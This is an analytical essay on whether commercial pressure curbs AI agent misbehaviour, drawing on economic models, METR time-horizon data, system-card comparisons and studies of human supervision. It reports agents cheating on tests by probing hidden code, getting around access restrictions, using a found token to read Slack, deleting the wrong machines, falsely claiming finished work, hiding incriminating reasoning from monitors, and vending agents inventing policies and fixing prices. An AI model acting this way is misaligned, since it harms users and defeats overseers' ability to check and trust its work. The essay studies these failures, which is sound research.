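Tsoy treats misbehaviour as a kind of error that becomes rarer with training, whereas Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, models an agent with its own objective. In his basic model, many identical firms each have a fixed amount of AI capacity, A. Each firm's agent puts part of this capacity, u, into useful work and diverts the rest, d, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. An honest but failed attempt at debugging counts as neither diversion nor misbehaviour. The owner then hires workers and combines their labour with the useful AI services to produce goods. After that, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's output, and this becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

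The agent chooses d to maximise

m × profit(u) + ψ × log(1 + d/d₀).

The first part is the firm's expected profit, where m is the share of profit firms expect to keep after allowing for the common loss. The second part is a proxy score, which measures apparent achievement that has no value to the owner. ψ is the weight the agent gives this score, and d₀ controls how quickly the reward from further diversion declines.

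Suppose the agent moves one small unit of capacity from useful work to the unauthorised task. It gives up m times the marginal profit, which is the profit that the last unit of useful capacity brings in. It gains ψ/(d₀ + d), the slope of the proxy score. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, the agent keeps diverting, so it stops where

m × marginal profit = ψ/(d₀ + d).

This is the agent's first-order condition. In one of Pinter's examples, ψ is 0.023, d₀ is 0.1 and the firm's total capacity is 1. The agent initially gains 0.23 per unit of capacity it diverts and loses 0.20 per unit in profit, so it diverts some capacity. If ψ were below 0.02 and other agents behaved, diverting any capacity would not be worthwhile, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

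### How wages restrain diversion

When agents everywhere divert more capacity, less AI is available for production. Workers and AI services are more productive together, so firms want fewer workers at the old wage. Because the number of workers is fixed in the model, wages fall until firms employ everyone again. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return some capacity to it. Total profit is still lower than it would have been without the diversion.

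In the example, if diversion halves useful capacity, marginal profit would rise by about 59% even with wages unchanged, because useful capacity is scarcer. Wages also fall by about 13%, which brings the total rise to about 74%. Most of the restraint therefore comes from diminishing returns, and a smaller part comes from the fall in wages.

In Pinter's basic model, the agent holds back only because it cares about its firm's profit and knows how doing useful work affects that profit. The model leaves out the market pressure that optimists usually have in mind, in which customers complain or switch to a better agent and developers respond to lost sales.

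### The common loss and the two outcomes

A common loss reduces profit but is assumed not to affect the proxy score. For example, a coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today even if the company later loses its income from the software. When agents expect a loss to be more likely, useful work becomes less attractive than the unauthorised task. They divert more to that task, which makes the loss even more likely and further weakens the incentive to do useful work.

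In Pinter's example, agents would divert about 1.4% of their capacity if no common loss were possible. When the loss is possible, they might divert 3%, or they might divert most of their capacity. The table gives all three levels of diversion at which the agents' expectations prove correct. The other columns are calculated from Pinter's formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Probability of the common loss | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
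|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

If every agent expects little diversion, profit looks safe and useful work seems worthwhile, so little diversion occurs. If every agent expects a lot of diversion, profit will probably disappear anyway, so each agent might as well pursue its score. The 35% outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations would grow until the economy reached one of the other two outcomes. Scarcity keeps the worst outcome from reaching 100% by making the last units of useful capacity extremely valuable.

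Pinter measures this feedback with Γ, the amount of further diversion each extra unit causes by raising the common risk. If Γ is 0.5, an initial increase of one unit eventually becomes two. If Γ is above 1, each round of diversion is larger than the one before, until scarcity slows the process. A small change in the agents' objective can therefore have a large effect. When ψ exceeds about 0.027, less than a fifth above its value in the example, the low-diversion outcome disappears and only the high one remains.

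The example is deliberately extreme, since the common loss destroys 99% of output and diverting 3% of capacity makes that loss 14% likely. The feedback also depends on assuming that the loss does not reduce the proxy score. If the loss reduced the score as much as it reduced profit, it would no longer change the agent's choice, although diversion would still put everyone at risk.

### Too much investment in one sector, too little in two

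Pinter next lets owners decide how much AI capacity to buy. Each owner foresees how its own agent will divide the capacity, but takes wages and the common risk as given, because a single firm is too small to affect either. When all firms expand together, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more capacity. This makes a common loss more likely, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work and puts everyone's income at greater risk. No owner counts these effects when deciding how much capacity to buy.

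Firms in a one-sector economy therefore invest too much if some diversion occurs and Γ is below 1. In Pinter's illustration, they choose a capacity of 1, but human welfare is highest at about 0.86. If owners had to hire workers before the agent divided its capacity, the wage effect would no longer cause overinvestment, but the effects of the common risk would remain.

With two sectors, firms can also invest too little in AI capacity. Suppose consumers buy a product made from software and devices, and firms in both sectors use agents. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, useful work on software becomes more profitable, and agents at software firms divert less of their capacity. In Pinter's example, agents at software firms initially divert about 61% of their capacity, while those at device makers divert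 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity for devices lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas an extra unit for software raises it by about 0.63. Device makers don't count the benefit they bring to the software sector, so they buy less capacity than would be best for society.

A regulator in this economy would need to know which sector to tax. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it falls on software firms or on both sectors, but lowers welfare if it falls only on device makers. When Pinter recalculated the example with 27 combinations of weights on the proxy score, expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them. It reduced total diversion in only 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gains from higher production outweighed the added risk. The benefit to the other sector disappears if buyers can substitute one good for another easily enough.

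### Paying for verification

In the basic model, owners cannot control how agents use their capacity. Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent from getting credit for code that only appears to work. More verification lowers the weight that the agent places on the proxy score, so it diverts less capacity.

More verification does not necessarily make people better off. Each owner decides how much to buy by estimating how much more useful work the verification will yield at current wages. When all firms verify more, they compete for the same workers, wages rise, and the useful work brings in less than each owner expected. Without the common risk, firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification. With the risk, extra verification also protects everybody's income, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

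The result is clearer if firms pay for verification by buying less capacity. In an invented example, a firm has 100 units of AI capacity, of which its agent diverts 10. The firm cuts its capacity to 97 units and spends the money saved on better tests, which reduce diversion to 7. It still has 90 units of useful capacity, but diversion falls by 30% and a common loss becomes less likely. Pinter shows that a small shift of this kind raises welfare when firms start from the choices that suit them best individually. A requirement to verify more could therefore achieve less than expected if firms kept expanding their capacity as before.

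### What Pinter's owners and agents know

The owner in Pinter's model knows the agent's goals exactly and can predict how much capacity it will divert. Real users often learn these things only after a problem occurs, if at all. An owner who overestimates how much useful work an agent does will probably buy too much capacity and too little verification, which would add to the overinvestment in the one-sector model.

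The assumptions about the agent are harder to defend. The agent has to care about its firm's profit and understand how wages and the risk of a common loss affect the value of its work. If it cared only about the proxy score, the left side of the first-order condition would be zero, and the agent would divert everything regardless of wages. Programmers' wages seem unlikely to influence an agent that skips 69 of 80 files. Greenblatt suspected that the faults he saw were habits learned in training rather than the pursuit of a coherent goal. If so, prices could affect an agent's behaviour mainly through the people who train, buy and supervise it, and Pinter leaves out most of their decisions.

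Agents in the basic model also act independently, although in practice many firms may use agents from the same provider. In an extension, Pinter lets one controller direct the agents at several firms. The controller recognises that diversion lowers the wages its client firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive. But it also recognises that diversion increases those firms' risk of a common loss. Concentrating control can therefore raise or lower diversion.

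To find plausible values for his model, Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. He collected three assessments under each model's name. The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly probability of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. All twelve assessments lead to a single outcome with low diversion, and the feedback from common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to that diversion.

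These figures rest on language models' estimates, not on measurements of how agents behave. Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an input, because the models estimated how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. He could not verify which exact model versions produced the answers. The models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could again produce three possible outcomes by combining values from within the ranges in one response, although no model had proposed that combination. The exercise shows which assumptions matter, but gives little reason to believe that actual diversion is low.

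### Tasks that grow longer

Neither paper models agents that take on longer tasks over time, but Tsoy's cost function allows a rough calculation. Suppose longer tasks make each accident four times as expensive, because more work depends on the faulty part, and nothing else changes. Commercial pressure would then lead the deployer that stopped at 400 data points to collect about 1,000. Accidents would become 37% rarer, but their total cost would still rise from 50 cents to about $1.26 per unit.

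If longer tasks also made accidents harder to notice, the deployer might not collect more data. Suppose it used to notice every accident and now notices only one in four. The higher cost of each accident and the lower chance of noticing it cancel out, so the deployer still collects 400 data points. Accidents are as common as before, and their true cost is $2.00 per unit. Longer tasks could also make training less effective, which would change β in ways nobody has estimated.

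Pinter addresses this question most closely in an exercise where AI takes over more of the tasks that people used to do. When the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55%, diversion drops from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI work becomes more valuable. Wages fall by about 11%. The exercise holds AI capacity fixed, and diversion could rise again if automation led firms to install more. It also varies how many kinds of task agents perform, but not how long they work before anyone checks the result.

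In Pinter's basic model, diversion depends on the ratio of the weight on the proxy score to the productivity of the economy. If longer tasks made real work 20% more productive and the proxy score 20% more attractive, agents would divert as much as before. If the score's attractiveness grew faster than productivity, for example because success became easier to fake on projects that few people can judge, diversion would increase. Verification could offset this, but Pinter assumes that its price does not depend on task length. The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lets the cost of checking rise with the delay before results are clear, but it does not include an agent that responds to being checked.

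## Whether misbehaviour falls as fast as tasks grow longer

Two growth rates decide whether commercial pressure keeps pace with longer tasks. Suppose an agent commits serious misbehaviour at a constant rate of h per hour, and what it has done so far in a task does not affect what it does next. The chance of at least one serious case in T hours of work is then

1 − exp(−hT).

If h is 0.1%, the chance of misbehaviour is about 0.1% in a one-hour task and 1.6% in a 16-hour task. If tasks grow eightfold in a year, to 128 hours, and h stays the same, the chance rises to 12%. Bringing it back to 1.6% requires an eightfold fall in h, to 0.0125%. Misbehaviour falls as fast as tasks grow longer, in this sense, when h falls by at least the same factor as T rises. If a developer only halved h over that year, it would still be a large improvement, but users would face a 6.2% chance per task, about four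 times the original 1.6%.

### What the formula assumes

The hourly rate may not be constant. Greenblatt saw most faults in large, difficult tasks, and an agent that has failed for ten hours may be more likely to take a shortcut than one that has just started. Suppose the rate rises in proportion to the time already worked, reaching 0.1% after one hour and 1.6% after sixteen. The chance of a serious case in a 16-hour task is then 12%, and keeping it at 12% in tasks eight times as long would require a 64-fold improvement. Nobody has published a measurement of how the rate changes during a run.

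Cases may also cluster in certain tasks, in which case the formula overstates the risk in long ones. METR found such clustering in ordinary success and failure. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If misbehaviour followed a similar pattern, with a rate of 1% per hour in one task out of ten and zero in the others, the average would still be 0.1% per hour. The chance of at least one serious case in a 128-hour task would be about 7% instead of 12%, though some users might have several cases in one task.

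The formula also uses the agent's run time, whereas forecasts usually use the time a person would need. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a 16-hour task in 3.2 hours, with a risk of about 0.3%. If its speed advantage stays the same, h still has to fall eightfold when tasks grow eightfold. If misbehaviour depends on the number of decisions rather than run time, working faster does not reduce the risk.

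Risk per task matters even if the expected number of serious cases depends only on the hours worked. A firm that buys 1,280 hours of agent work should then expect 1.28 serious cases whether it sets 80 tasks of 16 hours or ten of 128, but the longer tasks give people fewer natural points to inspect the work, so a fault has more time to spread. Firms that find longer tasks useful will probably also buy more hours.

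### How fast tasks are growing

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The 50% time horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 5 hours 20 minutes, about half an hour more than METR's earlier estimate. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the trend includes, as the table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the doubling times.

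| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Largest share of h that could remain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 27% |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14% |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 6% |
| Four-month doubling | about 122 days | 8 times | 12.5% |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure for METR's plot. This figure is close to METR's own estimate for models since 2023, and the rest of this section uses it as the standard.

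METR's tests have become less informative about the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed timed attempts at just five of these, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

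Errors in the human times matter less for the growth rate than for any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error could plausibly move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. If the doubling time is four months, a 10% change in either direction would put yearly growth between about 6.6 and 10 times. The post could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

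The same proportional increase in task length is also easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth in task length may overstate how much the models improved.

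The more serious doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter task lengths. He writes that the time horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, misbehaviour could fall more slowly and still keep pace with the growth in task length.

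METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published that update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

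Users can hand over tasks that are longer than an agent can reliably complete, as Greenblatt was doing when he encountered most of the faults he described. However, most of the turns recorded in Claude Code were very short. The length of the tasks users hand over may therefore grow faster or slower than the time horizon.

### When cheating changes the measurement

The formula treats misbehaviour and task length as separate quantities, but an agent that cheats can appear capable of longer tasks than it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it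 was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

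The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is roughly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A customer who inspects the work closely would get performance nearer to the 11.3-hour estimate. One who checks only whether the tests pass might believe the 270-hour estimate, give the model longer tasks, and run into more misbehaviour as a result.

METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of their review, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

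### Misbehaviour in successive models

Testing h requires giving successive models the same tasks, because a rise or fall between two different tests may come from the tests themselves. OpenAI has published most of these comparisons in its models' system cards.

In two of the comparisons from the first half of 2026, the newer model misbehaved more than the older one. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking when it replayed internal coding work, though nearly all of the difference was of low severity, according to Askayo (2026), a personal blog. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose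 three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost.

Sol improved in ChatGPT over the same period. OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than with GPT-5.5, but it made many comparisons and did not correct for the chance that some would look significant by luck. OpenAI suspected that misbehaviour in coding increased partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and it saw stronger effects when instructions emphasised persistence. Customers who want overnight work need a persistent agent, so demand for longer tasks may have raised h in coding.

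GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Each model continued from the earlier conversation and produced a new final turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitoring model then graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 or higher, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Lower-severity flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra.

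These rates are per turn, so the formula can use turns instead of hours. Over 100 independent turns, the chance of at least one serious flag would be about 13% with Sol and 6% with Astra. If the user gave Astra 200 turns of work because it is the better model, the chance would rise back to about 12%.

About ten weeks separate METR's report on Sol from Astra's release. If task length doubles every four months, tasks would grow by about 48% in that time, and h would need to fall by a third to keep pace. The 53% fall from Sol to Astra was more than enough. The record looks worse when measured from GPT-5.5, the release before Sol. Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5, so the fall from GPT-5.5 to Astra was smaller than 53%. Tasks would have more than doubled in length between April and September, so h needed to fall by more than half and at best barely kept pace. This is only a rough check, because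 OpenAI used different samples of work for the two comparisons and widened its categories of misbehaviour.

### Whether the improvement in Astra is real

The monitor found these cases mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch a serious case from Astra as one from Sol, the true rate would not have fallen. Astra showed awareness that it might be in a test on 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

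METR had anticipated part of this problem in June, before Astra's release. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less of this misbehaviour, because the models could have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI's best answer comes from tests of what the model did. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. The version users normally get must follow a confirmation policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. With this policy, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so Astra's rate was about 63% lower. The policy alone removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes, but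 it works by interrupting the user, who can't answer while asleep.

Other tests gave similar results. When an access restriction blocked the obvious route, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also planted a forbidden shortcut beside very difficult hacking problems. Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the tests to provoke misbehaviour, so their rates overstate what customers would see. It also cautioned that no failures in one test does not show that the model will respect limits elsewhere.

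Outside tests offer less support. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% of 100 runs for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's output mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

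The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested older models for cheating on hacking tasks with clear rules, as The Decoder reported. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the later models had about as many runs, these differences could easily be chance. To keep pace with task lengths doubling every four months, the rate would have had to fall to about 9% between METR's listing of GPT-5.4 in April and its report on Sol in late June. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, cheated in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

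| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces, with confirmation policy | Sol, 8.0% | Astra, 3.0% | Fell |
| Serious flags in simulated internal coding, per task | Sol, 0.135% | Astra, 0.063% | Fell |
| Attempts to get around access restrictions | Sol, 64% | Astra, 19% | Fell |
| False claims of finished work in ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | Sol, about 30% fewer | Fell |
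| Serious actions in simulated internal coding | GPT-5.5 | Sol, more | Rose |
| Flags for searching for credentials | Sol | Astra, more | Rose |
| Unsanctioned supplier attacks in AISI's simulations | Earlier OpenAI models | Astra, more | Rose |
| Cheating in AISI's hacking tests | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | Sol, 12.6% | No clear change |
| Severity levels in the GPT-5.6 card and earlier cards | Various | Various | Not comparable: OpenAI changed the levels |
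| Cheating in METR's tests and AISI's tests | Various | Various | Not comparable: different tasks and instructions |

One simulated task illustrates the kind of credential search that increased. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation had given it permission. The user might well be satisfied with the diagnosis and never ask how the agent reached it.

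Misbehaviour fell most in the areas OpenAI was monitoring. OpenAI developed the shortcut test after the Hugging Face break-in, although it says it did not train Astra on imitations of that test. Its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This fits the expectation, shared by optimists and Greenblatt, that developers will reduce the faults they can measure. Apart from AISI's cheating figures, the comparisons come from one developer's models over about half a year, too short a period to establish a trend in h.

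### Misbehaviour that makes money for the deployer

Pressure to reduce h comes from people who are harmed by the misbehaviour and can take their business elsewhere. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment in which the deployer stood to gain from it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in business settings, to have 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a vending machine business for a simulated year.

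Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer complaints. It paid $2 a day to operate, or $730 over the year, plus a fee for the text it processed. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither instructed them to break rules nor forbade it. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals.

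The agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation in the product, and invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Some agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel, which broke down when one member discovered another was undercutting the agreed price. Soltes said the misconduct was deliberate, because the agents' reasoning showed them choosing it to increase profit.

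At first, agents weighed refund requests carefully. Later they dismissed most of them, often without reading them, because the processing fee meant that thinking about a refund cost money. Bengio and Singhal had suggested that developers' efforts to save computation make agents careless. Here the deployer's bill for computation seems to have had a similar effect, without further training.

Whether such conduct counts as misbehaviour depends on whether the deployer would object to it, as with the imagined agent that evades a bank's fraud detection. The drinks customer who received a faulty product bears the loss but doesn't buy AI models, so the developer loses no sale. The developer could even gain from selling an agent that earns more.

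This misbehaviour has not clearly disappeared in more capable models. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench, another simulated vending business, while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Both results come from simulations in which nobody lost real money, so they do not show how often an agent in a real shop would do the same.

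Deployers may also find it easier to accept misconduct when they have not spelled it out. Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, people were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the act to an AI system, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. This was especially true when they could set a broad goal, such as "maximise profit", instead of giving explicit instructions to be dishonest. The underlying paper, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), also found that language models carried out fully unethical instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Deployers can therefore make an agent more honest by writing such rules, but those who profit from the misconduct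 have little reason to do so.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer might be to hold the managers who oversee an agent responsible for what it does, which would give them a reason to supervise it. He also pointed out that much of the promised saving disappears if a person has to be involved in every decision.

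## How closely people supervise agents in use

Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 is the largest published record of how people supervise agents. It covers millions of interactions from two sources. The Claude Code data consists of whole sessions, which show how long the agent ran, what the user approved and when the user stepped in. The data from the public API, through which other companies build products on Claude, is a sample of 998,481 single actions without the sessions around them. Anthropic's staff could not read the data because of privacy rules, so Claude classified it, and the staff checked its labels against internal data where they could.

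The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that regular users also came to trust the agent and gave it bigger tasks, and that the product improved. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from the holidays, perhaps to more tightly defined work.

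Users also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, meaning that the user approved no action manually. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

### Earned trust or fading attention

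Anthropic thinks these users changed how they supervise, making fewer but better-targeted checks. Beginners who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than customers gave them, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells autonomous agents.

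The same figures could also mean that people tire of prompts, turn them off, and interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but Anthropic's list of reasons, which is not exhaustive, has no separate category for that. The interruptions show that people follow the agent's progress, but not that they would notice if it deleted a file.

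A rough calculation also suggests that a change of method doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. It assumes that interruptions depend only on whether a session runs on auto-approval, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. A gap that large seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also set harder tasks, which need more correction, a possibility Anthropic mentions. Users who lost confidence in the agent may also have left before their 750th session, which would make those who remained look more trusting.

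In the API data, people seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The decline is unsurprising, since complex tasks have more steps to approve, but most of the faults Greenblatt reported also occurred in these tasks. However, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible, and 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

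Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing whether people who stop approving actions still catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic later studied a similar question, but with hired testers instead of its customers.

### Prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. To justify the change, Anthropic published data showing that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post on how it built the mode. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

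A high approval rate is consistent with careful supervision. If one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous prompt and has no other objections would approve 99.9% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. They have to read a plan to reject it for such a reason, so the 39% is good evidence that people read plans.

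*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with independent data from real programming sessions in public code repositories. Finishing a plan and asking to start work made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Users evidently see the end of planning as the moment to redirect the agent, before it has changed any code.

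A plan is written for a person to read and concerns the result they want, whereas a permission prompt often shows a technical command in the middle of a job. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one software practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

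### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check used in auto mode.

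The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic reports.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval would have added very little to the automated check here. Sending every command that passed the check to a tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so people and software tended to miss the same ones.

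Testers also did worse later in a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and ordinary users could develop it too, since Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code.

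The experiment gives a poor estimate of how often real users catch dangerous commands. The testers had a reason to finish quickly, and the test environment held nothing worth protecting, so some may have recognised the danger and approved anyway. A developer would probably look harder at a prompt that named their own database. But real misbehaviour is often harder to spot than the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

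The setting also removed the main advantage a user has over any automated check, which is knowing what they meant. In its earlier post, Anthropic tried the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. A tester working in someone else's codebase may not know at once whether that was the intention, as the user would.

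In the same post, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, a rate low enough that the agent can usually find another route without interrupting anyone. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping prompts, and arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

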